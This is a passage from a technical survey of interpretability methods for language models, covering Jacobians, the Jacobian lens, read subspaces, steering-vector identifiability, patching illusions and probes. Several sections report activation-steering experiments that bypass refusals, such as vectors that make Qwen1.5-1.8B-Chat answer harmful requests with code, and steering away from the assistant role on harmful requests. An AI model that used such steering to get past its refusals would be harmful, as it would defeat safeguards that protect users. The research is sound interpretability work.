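Reverse mode, which training uses, computes $J^\top w$ instead. If $w$ picks out the difference between two logits, the result is the gradient of that difference with respect to the stream, taken through the rest of the model. Its dot product with any concept vector gives the vector's first-order effect on the difference. Forward mode therefore takes less compute for one vector and many outputs, and reverse mode takes less for many vectors and one output.

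We can check the Jacobian's product with $v$ against the finite difference $\big(o(h+\varepsilon v)-o(h-\varepsilon v)\big)/2\varepsilon$. Curvature distorts the finite difference if $\varepsilon$ is too large, and rounding error dominates it if $\varepsilon$ is too small, especially in 16-bit arithmetic. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares the two for video classifiers in 64-bit arithmetic and finds relative differences of at most 0.000041.

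A split against $J$ takes more computation than one product because it needs the singular vectors of $J$. Alternating products with $J$ and $J^\top$ finds the strongest singular directions quickly but not the weakest. Finding the weakest generally requires computing all $d$ columns of $J$, which takes 4,096 products for one source position of one prompt in LLaMA-2 7B.

### Why a sharp null space is unlikely

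A single value map sends most directions to zero, but the residual connection also carries every vector past the map unchanged. Block $k$ removes a vector $v$ from the stream only if it writes the exact negative, $F_kv=-v$. A vector that every block maps to zero reaches the last layer unchanged. A vector has little effect on the logits only if later blocks erase it, or if it ends up in the effective null space of the unembedding or along the final activation.

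Suppose no $F_k$ changes a vector by more than a tenth of its length. Each block then preserves at least 90% of the length, so 32 blocks preserve at least $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%, and stretch the vector by at most a factor of $1.1^{32}$, or about 21. The Jacobian to the final activation therefore has no null space, but it could still amplify one direction 600 times as strongly as another. Real blocks often exceed this limit, so exact cancellation is possible, though it would take a coincidence or a learned mechanism.

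The final normalisation creates an exact null direction. In an RMSNorm model, lengthening the final activation without changing its direction has no effect on the normalised result (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Any vector that $J$ maps to a multiple of the final activation therefore has no effect on the logits at that position. This null direction varies between prompts and positions because the final activation does.

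### The Jacobian lens

Averaging over many prompts gives one matrix per layer instead of one per prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced such an average as the Jacobian lens:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change at layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is the same or a later position at the final layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Averaging is meant to find what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one particular prompt. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the normalisation and the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. Setting $J_\ell=I$ gives the logit lens.

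Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is the lens vector of one token, $v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding row with the normalisation folded in. Murphy and Brostow show that adding the same small vector $\delta$ at every position raises the token's score before the final division, summed over the output positions, by an average amount proportional to $v_t^\top\delta$. A lens vector is therefore a row of a read matrix and transforms like a probe under a change of coordinates, although both papers also use lens vectors for steering.

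Much of the pattern in the lens vectors comes from the residual connection. Murphy and Brostow tested whether the cosines between vectors for the same 1,456 words form similar patterns in language models from different families, scored from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. Lens vectors from late layers scored 0.78, and the unembedding rows alone scored 0.64. When they replaced the trained blocks of ten models with random ones but kept the trained unembedding, the lens vectors still scored 0.57.

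### Splitting with a few token vectors

The lens doesn't provide a small read subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors may span the whole stream, and projecting onto their span would then change nothing. Gurnee and colleagues instead approximate a vector as closely as possible with a combination of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of such combinations the J-space. They choose the lens vectors one at a time, using an algorithm called gradient pursuit.

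This split isn't an orthogonal projection onto a fixed subspace, so the earlier formulas don't carry over. Suppose two tokens have lens vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the approximation may use only one of them. The vector $(3,2)$ splits into a J-space part $(3,0)$ and a remainder $(0,2)$, while $(2,3)$ splits into $(0,3)$ and $(2,0)$. The J-space parts are perpendicular, as are the remainders, but the original vectors have a cosine of 0.92. All of their similarity comes from the dot products between one vector's J-space part and the other's remainder, which would be zero with a fixed subspace. The vector $(-3,-2)$ has no J-space part because the coefficients can't be negative.

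In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best combination of 16 lens vectors accounted for a median of 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream would account for only 0.4% of a random vector's squared length, but the algorithm picks its 16 directions from the whole vocabulary. The best 16 of 128,000 random directions would account for about 6%. Real lens vectors are not spread evenly, and the width of Claude's stream is not public, so the true chance level could be higher or lower. The 6–7% share alone is therefore weak evidence that concept vectors align with lens vectors more than chance would predict.

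The evidence from interventions is much stronger. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's concept vector for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. The remainders therefore acted indirectly, through later layers that rewrote them into lens directions. However, the lens is derived from effects on output tokens, so naming a word is the kind of behaviour it should capture best.

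### Do later components favour lens vectors?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that lens vectors form a format that many components read. They passed single directions of equal length through the next layer's MLP and compared the output's length with that for random directions. In the middle layers the ratio reached about 10 for lens vectors, but it stayed near 1 for the output weights of neurons in the preceding MLP.

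For attention, they looked for heads that strongly pass on a direction and preserve it, so that the output resembles the original direction more than it resembles other directions of the same kind. The best heads for lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for neuron outputs or for randomly rotated lens vectors. When they switched off the top 1% of heads, 67% of the lens's original top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25 in the most affected middle layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

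Part of the MLP result follows from how the lens works. Each lens vector contains a term $F_1^\top(\dots)u_t$, where $F_1$ belongs to the next block, and multiplying by $F_1^\top$ favours the directions that block responds to most strongly. Lens vectors would therefore lean towards directions that the next MLP amplifies even if the model had no shared format. Sparse autoencoder latents provide a partly independent check because their training doesn't use the Jacobian. The latents most aligned with the lens also received the most amplification, in some layers more than the lens vectors. But the researchers chose those latents by their alignment with the lens, so the objection still partly applies. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that an MLP may respond differently when a direction is combined with the rest of an activation.

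### What averaging hides

If a vector raises a token's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. The averaged Jacobian would class the vector as unread, although it has an effect on every prompt. This could easily happen with vectors that act through attention scores, since their effect depends on the keys in the prompt. Averaging squared lengths instead avoids the cancellation, because

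$$\mathbb E\lVert Jv\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb E[J]\,v\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert(J-\mathbb E[J])v\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the part the lens misses. Estimating it takes one Jacobian-vector product per prompt and source position, which is little compute for a single concept vector.

The average also mixes immediate effects with effects hundreds of tokens later, and a concept that matters in one prompt out of a thousand hardly changes the average. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they count only effects at the same position or freeze the attention patterns. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the lens gives mostly meaningless tokens. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something that the average misses.

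*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used the lens to compare steering vectors from 31 languages. Each vector was the difference between Qwen3-32B's activations as an ordinary assistant and its activations while playing a role. The raw cosines with the English vector ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two independent English vectors. Yet in 26 languages, the first lens vector that gradient pursuit chose was the one for "recommendations" or "policies".

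This suggests that the vectors share some of their effect on the output, but one shared token is a coarse measure. Yoo and colleagues also steered the model away from the assistant role while it answered harmful requests in nine languages. Steering with a language's own vector produced clear, useful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering with the English vector. The difference is small but statistically clear, so the vectors are not fully interchangeable.

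### Are steering vectors non-identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath make a broader claim, that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. Their proof is short. For a small strength $\alpha$, steering changes the logits on prompt $x$ by about $\alpha J(x)v$. If $J(x)v_0=0$, then

$$J(x)(v+\beta v_0)=J(x)v\quad\text{for every number }\beta,$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

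The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a single $v_0$ that the Jacobian sends to zero on every prompt. The final normalisation supplies such a vector only for one output position of one prompt, and a different one for the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that different prompts could together rule out every candidate, but assume they don't, reasoning that the weights determine the null space. The Jacobian also depends on the activations, however, and they didn't measure whether its null spaces on different prompts overlap.

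Venkatesh and Kurapath's figures of 86% and 94% for the null space came from the covariance of activations, which shows where activations vary, not which changes affect the output. Suppose the activations vary only along the first coordinate and the later layers read only the second. The covariance would class the second coordinate as null, although it is the only one that matters for steering. An informal experiment on GPT-2 suggests some relation between variance and effect on the output. Random steering vectors had much more effect when they followed the covariance of real activations than when every direction was equally likely. But a smaller effect doesn't show that a direction is null, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they haven't verified that the null space of the covariance matches the set of directions that don't affect the output.

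Their logit measurements show directly that perpendicular vectors are not null. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards formality moved the logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, perpendicular vectors moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as far as the steering vector did, and Llama's 54–84% as far.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the claimed null space. If 86% of Qwen's directions were null, a random vector would have only 14% of its squared length, or 37% of its length, in the remaining directions. It should move the logits about 37% as far as a steering vector that lies entirely in those directions, assuming the model amplifies all of those directions equally. For Llama, the figure would be 24%. The null space could still be that large if the steering vectors also lay mostly inside it, but then the model would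 read them little better than random vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same measurements differently. They divide the shift from adding the perpendicular vector by the distance between the logits under $v$ and the logits under a random vector of the same length. The ratio was 0.67–0.73 for Qwen and 0.47–0.68 for Llama, and they treat values below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But the denominator includes two changes, removing $v$ and adding the random vector. A model that amplified every direction equally, and so had no null space, would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, which is within Qwen's range.

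Llama's lower ratios have a similar explanation. If the shifts from $v$ and from a random vector are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between them, which is the denominator. For formality on Llama, shifts of 119.1 and 64.4 predict a distance of 135.4, and the measured distance is 136.6. The same calculation is within 15% of the measured distance for all ten model-trait combinations. The ratios are therefore about what one would expect if Llama simply amplified the steering vectors somewhat more than random ones.

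Classifiers still gave the steered texts similar scores. Across 50 random perpendicular vectors per trait, the average difference in score was between 0.08 and 0.29 standard deviations. This can happen because a score is a single number, so to first order it depends on $v$ only through the dot product $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score. The null space of this one-row reader has $d-1$ dimensions. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $g$, so it will hardly change the score even if it moves the logits a lot. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a similar explanation, that random changes to the logits average out across tokens.

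Their data therefore support the weaker claim that one behavioural score can't identify a steering vector, because the score fixes only one component of the vector. They leave open whether the full logits on many prompts could identify it. The scores also weren't always similar. In a comparison across types of prompt, they differed by up to about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

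Their other evidence, raw cosines as low as −0.54 between vectors from two extraction methods, is also weaker than it looks. One vector was a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the software could equally have returned the opposite vector and a cosine of +0.54.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

In 2024, a researcher found a more striking case of different vectors with similar effects. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8 of the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, made the model answer a harmful request with Python code instead of a refusal. The researcher then used gradient descent to find a perpendicular vector that produced the same average activations at layer 16, and repeated the search, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code. They had to be much longer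 than the original, about 20 units, and the ones the researcher scaled down to length 7 stopped working.

A later analysis found that different coding vectors produced nearly collinear activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The search had optimised for this, so the finding confirms that the search worked but doesn't explain why so many solutions exist. The analysis attributed the convergence to the nonlinear layers in between, but a linear map can also send perpendicular vectors to the same output, as with $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ at the start.

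A competing explanation is that there is one true coding direction and each vector contains a little of it. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can each have a cosine of up to $1/\sqrt{800}$, about 0.035. At length 20, each would push the activation 0.7 units along the true direction. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to push as far.

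This works out numerically, but it makes the risky prediction that about one random vector in 18 should also produce code at length 20. In this model's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a given direction has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one in 18 would reach the cosine of 0.035 that is assumed to be enough.

The results with averaged vectors are also a problem for the explanation. Averaging 20 of the vectors keeps their shared component and shrinks the rest, so the average should still produce code, but the model refused. With the average of two vectors, the model sometimes produced code and sometimes refused. Multiplying the average of $n$ vectors by $\sqrt n$, which restores the original length, made the model produce code again.

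A response that grows with the square of the vector's length would fit these results better. Suppose the effect of a vector is the sum of its squared components along the 800 directions. Then shortening a vector from 20 to 7 leaves 12% of the effect, averaging two vectors leaves half, averaging 20 leaves 5%, and restoring the length restores all of it. Reversing a vector's sign would still produce code, whereas a first-order response would reverse. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, the failure of the plain averages indicates that the Jacobian at the unsteered activation can't explain the 800 vectors by itself.

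### Large steering strengths

The Jacobian describes only the first term in the effect of steering,

$$o(h+sv)-o(h)=s\,Jv+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\,H(v,v)+\cdots,$$

where $H(v,v)$ collects the second derivatives along $v$. Doubling the strength doubles the first term and quadruples the second. For a vector in the null space of $J$, the first term is zero at every strength, so the whole effect comes from terms that the Jacobian leaves out.

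Normalisation alone makes the linear prediction fail. If we add a perpendicular vector of length $s$ to an activation of length 10 and normalise the result to length 1, the component along the added vector is $s/\sqrt{100+s^2}$, while the Jacobian predicts $s/10$.

| Length of added vector | Predicted component | Actual component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
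| 20 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

Murphy and Brostow steer language models by adding a vector as long as the activation. At that length, the prediction is 41% too large. They compare how steering ranks the other words, which is less sensitive to this error because dividing everything by the same number doesn't change a ranking. The error is harder to correct when a large added vector opens a closed MLP gate, as in the earlier example, or moves a head's attention to another token.

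Venkatesh and Kurapath call the linearization error negligible up to $\alpha=3$ because $v$ and $v$ plus a perpendicular vector kept receiving similar scores. That comparison doesn't test linearity, since two strongly nonlinear responses can produce similar scores. Also, the relevant quantity is the length of the push relative to the activation, which $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine.

Averaging the Jacobian along the way from the unsteered to the steered activation removes the error completely, because

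$$o(h+v)-o(h)=\left(\int_0^1J(h+sv)\,ds\right)v .$$

Cheng and colleagues' average over ten steering strengths approximates this integral for their measure of refusal. But the averaged matrix depends on $v$, so two steering vectors generally have different matrices and no common read subspace. The path average helps trace an effect to particular components. The total effect is simpler to measure by running the model with and without the vector and subtracting the logits. Dividing this difference by $s$ at several strengths and comparing the result with $Jv$ shows how far the linear approximation holds for a given vector and prompt.

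## Testing the split by intervention

A split computed from weights predicts that the read part carries the vector's effect on one reader. A researcher can test this by steering with each part separately and comparing the results. Ablation and patching are also useful, but both can give a vector an effect that the model's own computation never produces.

### The protocol

1. Split $v$ into its read part $Pv$ and its unread part $Qv$, with $Q=I-P$, for one reader and one cut-off.
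2. Steer with $v$, $Pv$ and $Qv$ at their natural lengths, using the same prompts, positions and strength.
3. Repeat with $Pv$ and $Qv$ stretched to the length of $v$.
4. Repeat with a few dozen random vectors from the read subspace and as many from the unread subspace, at the same lengths.
5. Ablate $v$, $Pv$ and $Qv$ one at a time.
6. In every run, measure both the target behaviour and general damage, such as the loss on ordinary text or the share of answers in a valid format.

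A random read vector is a sum of the kept singular vectors with independent normal coefficients. A random unread vector is a random vector in all $d$ dimensions minus its projection onto the span of the kept singular vectors.

Comparing the two parts at their natural lengths shows how much each contributes to the effect of $v$. To first order the contributions add up, because $J(Pv)+J(Qv)=Jv$, so a large discrepancy means that the steering is too strong for a linear approximation. Comparing them at matched lengths shows which direction has the larger effect at the same length, but it can require stretching the read part a lot. If the read share is 8%, the chance level for one head of GPT-2 small, the read part is 28% as long as $v$ and the unread part 96% as long. Stretching this read part to the length of $v$ makes it 3.5 times as long as it is in $v$, and it may then have effects that $v$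 never has.

To ablate a part, let $d$ be the unit vector along it and replace each activation $h$ with

$$h-(d^\top h-m)\,d,$$

where $m$ is the average of $d^\top h$ over ordinary text. This removes the natural variation along $d$. Steering shows whether the model can respond to a direction, and ablation shows whether the model's normal behaviour depends on it.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
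| $Pv$ works about as well as $v$, and $Qv$ no better than random unread vectors | The effect comes from directions the reader reads |
| $Qv$ works, but random unread vectors of the same length do not | Another reader uses $Qv$, or a layer in between rewrites it |
| $Qv$ and random unread vectors work equally well | The added length matters, through the normalisation or through general damage |
| $Pv$ works only when stretched | The reader responds to the direction, but $v$ contains little of it |
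| $v$ works, but neither part does | The response has a threshold, or the parts interact |
| Steering with a part works, but ablating it changes nothing | The model doesn't normally use the direction, or it holds the same information elsewhere |

The first result supports the split but doesn't prove that the chosen reader is responsible, since other components read $Pv$ too. To test the reader's role, one can steer with $v$ and subtract $Pv$ only at that reader's input, much as Cheng and colleagues subtracted their steering vector at the value maps. If the behaviour persists, the reader's direct response to $Pv$ wasn't necessary for it.

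If steering with the unread part $Qv$ changes the model's output, freezing the normalisation divisors at their unsteered values removes any effect through them. An easier check is to reverse the sign of $Qv$. If $Qv$ is perpendicular to the activation, adding and subtracting it lengthen the activation equally, so an effect through the divisors stays the same, while an effect through another component that reads $Qv$ reverses, at least for small steering strengths. If the effect remains when the divisors are frozen, subtracting $Qv$ from the inputs of other components, one group at a time, can locate the component that reads it.

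### A disconnected direction plus a dormant one

Steering uses a vector only as a displacement, whereas patching along a vector first uses it to measure how two activations differ and then as the displacement that transfers the difference. The measurement and the displacement can depend on different parts of the vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can then produce an effect that neither part produces alone.

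Their main case is an MLP's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which reads the activations of the MLP's neurons and writes to the stream. In GPT-2 small, it has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the neuron activations on two prompts. Patching from A into B along a unit vector $v$ gives

$$a_B'=a_B+\big(v^\top(a_A-a_B)\big)\,v .$$

Now let $v=(n+r)/\sqrt2$, where $n$ and $r$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The direction $n$ is disconnected, meaning that no later component responds to it ($W_{\text{out}}n=0$), but the two prompts differ along it. The direction $r$ is dormant. It would change the output if something moved the activation along it, but the prompts hardly differ there, so $r^\top a_A\approx r^\top a_B$. The measured difference therefore comes from $n$ alone:

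$$v^\top(a_A-a_B)\approx\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,n^\top(a_A-a_B).$$

The displacement, however, points along both directions, and $W_{\text{out}}$ passes on only the part along $r$:

$$W_{\text{out}}a_B'\approx W_{\text{out}}a_B+\tfrac12\big(n^\top(a_A-a_B)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}r .$$

Patching along $n$ alone has no effect because $W_{\text{out}}n$ is zero, and patching along $r$ alone has no effect because there is no difference along $r$ to transfer. Patching along a direction that combines $n$ and $r$ with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ has an effect proportional to $\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is largest at 45°, where the weights are equal.

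Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $h=x\,(1,0,1)$, and outputs the dot product of $h$ with $(0,2,1)$, which is always $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from the input 5, with $h=(5,0,5)$, into the input 1, with $h=(1,0,1)$.

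| Patched direction | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(5,0,1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(1,0,5)$ | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(3,2,1)$ | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the third, but it works by setting the second value to 2, which no input to this network produces.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. With $m=0$, ablating $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ on the input 1 gives $(0.5,-0.5,1)$ and an output of 0, the same output as ablating the third value. Ablating either of the first two values by itself leaves the output at 1, so the protocol ablates the parts separately.

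Steering avoids the original form of the problem because it doesn't involve measuring a coordinate, and the disconnected part of the vector lies in the null space. But steering along a dormant direction can still change the output. Adding $(0,1,0)$ to the hidden values raises the output by 2, so successful steering is not evidence that the network uses the direction. Difference-in-means vectors are fairly safe here because the classes, by definition, don't differ along a dormant direction, but probes and trained steering vectors lack this protection.

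### A learned direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier work had traced the answer to heads in layers 7 and 8 that send the position of the repeated name through the stream to later "name mover" heads. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched its neuron activations and the stream after layer 8 with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. They defined the read part of the stream by stacking the query maps of three name mover heads, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions.

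They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, and measured the percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that the patch removed. Above 100%, the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit.

| Patched | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
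| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction closes almost half the gap, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly widens it. Removing the part of the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores cuts the effect by more than two thirds. If the logits respond roughly linearly, that part accounts for about five sixths of the difference that the patch transfers.

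A read share would not have exposed this, because it describes the displacement and doesn't show whether the read or the unread part measures the difference. The read part has a length of about 0.75, so the share is roughly 56%, more than twice the chance level of 25%. The learned stream direction has a higher share, 83%, and keeps most of its effect without the unread part, but 56% would not have looked suspicious in advance.

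Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The effect also appeared in 100-dimensional subspaces. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that any MLP between two communicating components is likely to contain such a direction. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, some neuron direction writes whatever the later component reads. The MLP's input carries the concept, so the concept usually shows up somewhere in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ too. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

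In a second task, they found directions that made a model complete a sentence about one landmark with another landmark's city. The effect again disappeared when they patched only the read part. They think this explains why ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to $W_{\text{out}}$, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. ROME's edits closely resemble patches along a direction with a large unread part.

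### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information, and that even a faithful direction can have a large unread part. The earlier layers determine the directions along which inputs vary, and those directions can lie in a later matrix's null space.

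In their toy network example, they project the faithful direction $(0,0,1)$ onto $(0,2,1)$, which gives a read part of $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along this part preserves only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify the faithful direction as illusory.

That 20% depends on the length chosen for the read part. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, which shrinks the effect twice, once in the measurement and once in the displacement. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling but claim it would make the faithful direction look even worse. The rescaled read part of the misleading direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, also has the full effect, so both directions pass the test at length 1. At the reduced length, the misleading direction does better (40%). The reader has only one row, so patching along that row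 replaces everything it reads. The toy network is too small for the test to work at either length.

In the toy network, the read share is 20% for the faithful direction and 40% for the misleading one, and the chance level is 33%. Ranking the two by read share would therefore favor the misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues call these labels artificial, because a rotation of the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions.

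Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers. They routinely see rates around 85% for good DAS results, so they regard the search for this direction as a failure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting flipped answers is too coarse a way to measure the effect of one component among several, and that three components with this effect would together change the answer.

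Wu and colleagues are right that a large unread part is normal and isn't a sign of a bad vector, and this applies whenever a read share is measured. But the case against the MLP direction doesn't depend on the row-space test, because patching the whole MLP had no useful effect and random weights worked just as well as trained ones. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

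### Parts that outdo the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a more general puzzle. On the CausalGym benchmark, patching only the part of the state that DAS learns gives a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state, even though the whole state contains that part.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, patching along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by $(g^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. Over a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors, these effects add up to $g^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4, patching along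 $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4, and patching along $(0,0,1)$ raises it by 4. Patching the whole state therefore raises it by $4-4+4=4$.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(g^\top\Delta+\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

and the best direction lies midway between $g$ and $\Delta$. In the toy network, $g=(0,2,1)$ and $\Delta=(4,0,4)$, so the maximum is 8.3, about twice the effect of the whole state. That direction is no better a description of the network than $(0,0,1)$. A search that rewards larger effects will still prefer it.

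Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for DAS, is such a reward because it keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that penalises overshooting the effect of switching the whole input. Across fourteen models, changing only the loss brought the learned effect just before the output from far above that target to close to it. With cross-entropy on film reviews, for example, patching one direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as switching the input did. At most sites inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state, including at some sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Most of this excess came through attention.

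The GPT-2 results fit this account, even in the case that Makelov and colleagues present as a success. Patching along their residual stream direction removed 140.7% of the gap, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. They also tested the gradient of the name mover heads' attention, a direction that was not trained on the effect of a patch, and it removed 111.5%.

Any patching test of a split therefore needs the effect of the whole state as a reference. If the read part scores 120% and the full vector scores 100%, the unread part may have been reducing the effect through another component that reads it, so the higher score doesn't show that projection purified the vector.

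### Probes and the directions a model uses

Probes have a problem of their own, because fitting can put most of a probe's weight on directions that hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues derive the weight that a least-squares probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose one component has a covariance of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the quiet component makes up 99.99% of the probe's squared length. With $\lambda/n=0.01$, both weights are about 0.1.

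In the toy transformer that Emneby and colleagues trained, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised birth-year probe was at 85° to the direction that DAS found, and the best penalised probe was at 26°. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the span of the 100 quiet components with the most weight, to check whether quiet components might work in combination. DAS found no effective direction, though these 100 held only 35% of the squared weight. The penalised probe wasn't just following variance, since its direction had a variance of 3.8, while the largest component had a variance of 25,570.

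These swaps are so small along the quiet directions that only steering at matched length would show whether those directions affect later components. Either way, the read share of an unpenalised probe mostly reflects how much later components read from a few quiet directions. It is worth refitting a probe with several penalties before splitting it, to see whether the read share changes.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report a well-regularised probe that also missed the directions the model uses. They asked Gemma 2 2B how many days lie between two dates. The probe, trained on layer 1, recovered the day of the year almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$), but ablating its directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as ablating random ones. Ablating a four-dimensional subspace trained for its causal effect at the same layer lowered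 accuracy from 42% to 0%. The average angle between the two subspaces was 88°. The angle expected by chance between two random planes in 2,304 dimensions is 88.3°, because the squared cosines average $2/2304$.

The pattern recurred in three other models of up to 9 billion parameters and on two further tasks. For single-digit addition, ablating the probe didn't reduce performance, while ablating the causal subspace reduced it by 68 points. A probe on an untrained Pythia 1.4B also recovered dates well ($R^2=0.96$), so a probe can decode dates even from a model that hasn't learned to use them.

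The probe's failure under ablation is convincing, but the causal subspace is harder to interpret. Fadnavis and colleagues trained it under ablation, which can exploit disconnected and dormant directions. They describe the training as minimising the model's error on the task, but that would favour harmless ablations and doesn't fit the collapse they report. The sparse-autoencoder latents closest to the subspace respond to forms of "to be", so ablating it may stop the model from parsing the question. The ablation also broke more than date arithmetic, since it raised the negative log-probability of the answer by 69, whereas guessing uniformly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give only about 12.5 per token. However, accuracy on date arithmetic fell 12.6 times as much as it did on average on unrelated prompts.

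A read share could easily miss this kind of failure. A value map with 256 rows could read all four causal directions and both probe directions, giving both sets a read share of 100% even if they are perpendicular to each other. Lying in a read subspace is a weak condition when the subspace is much larger than the part that matters for the task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, investigated which parts of a direction that affects behaviour are responsible for its effect. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly and took an established truth probe at layer 20. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by the dot product of each latent's direction with the probe and by the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with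 0.6 expected by chance.

Next they ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers changed.

| Ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

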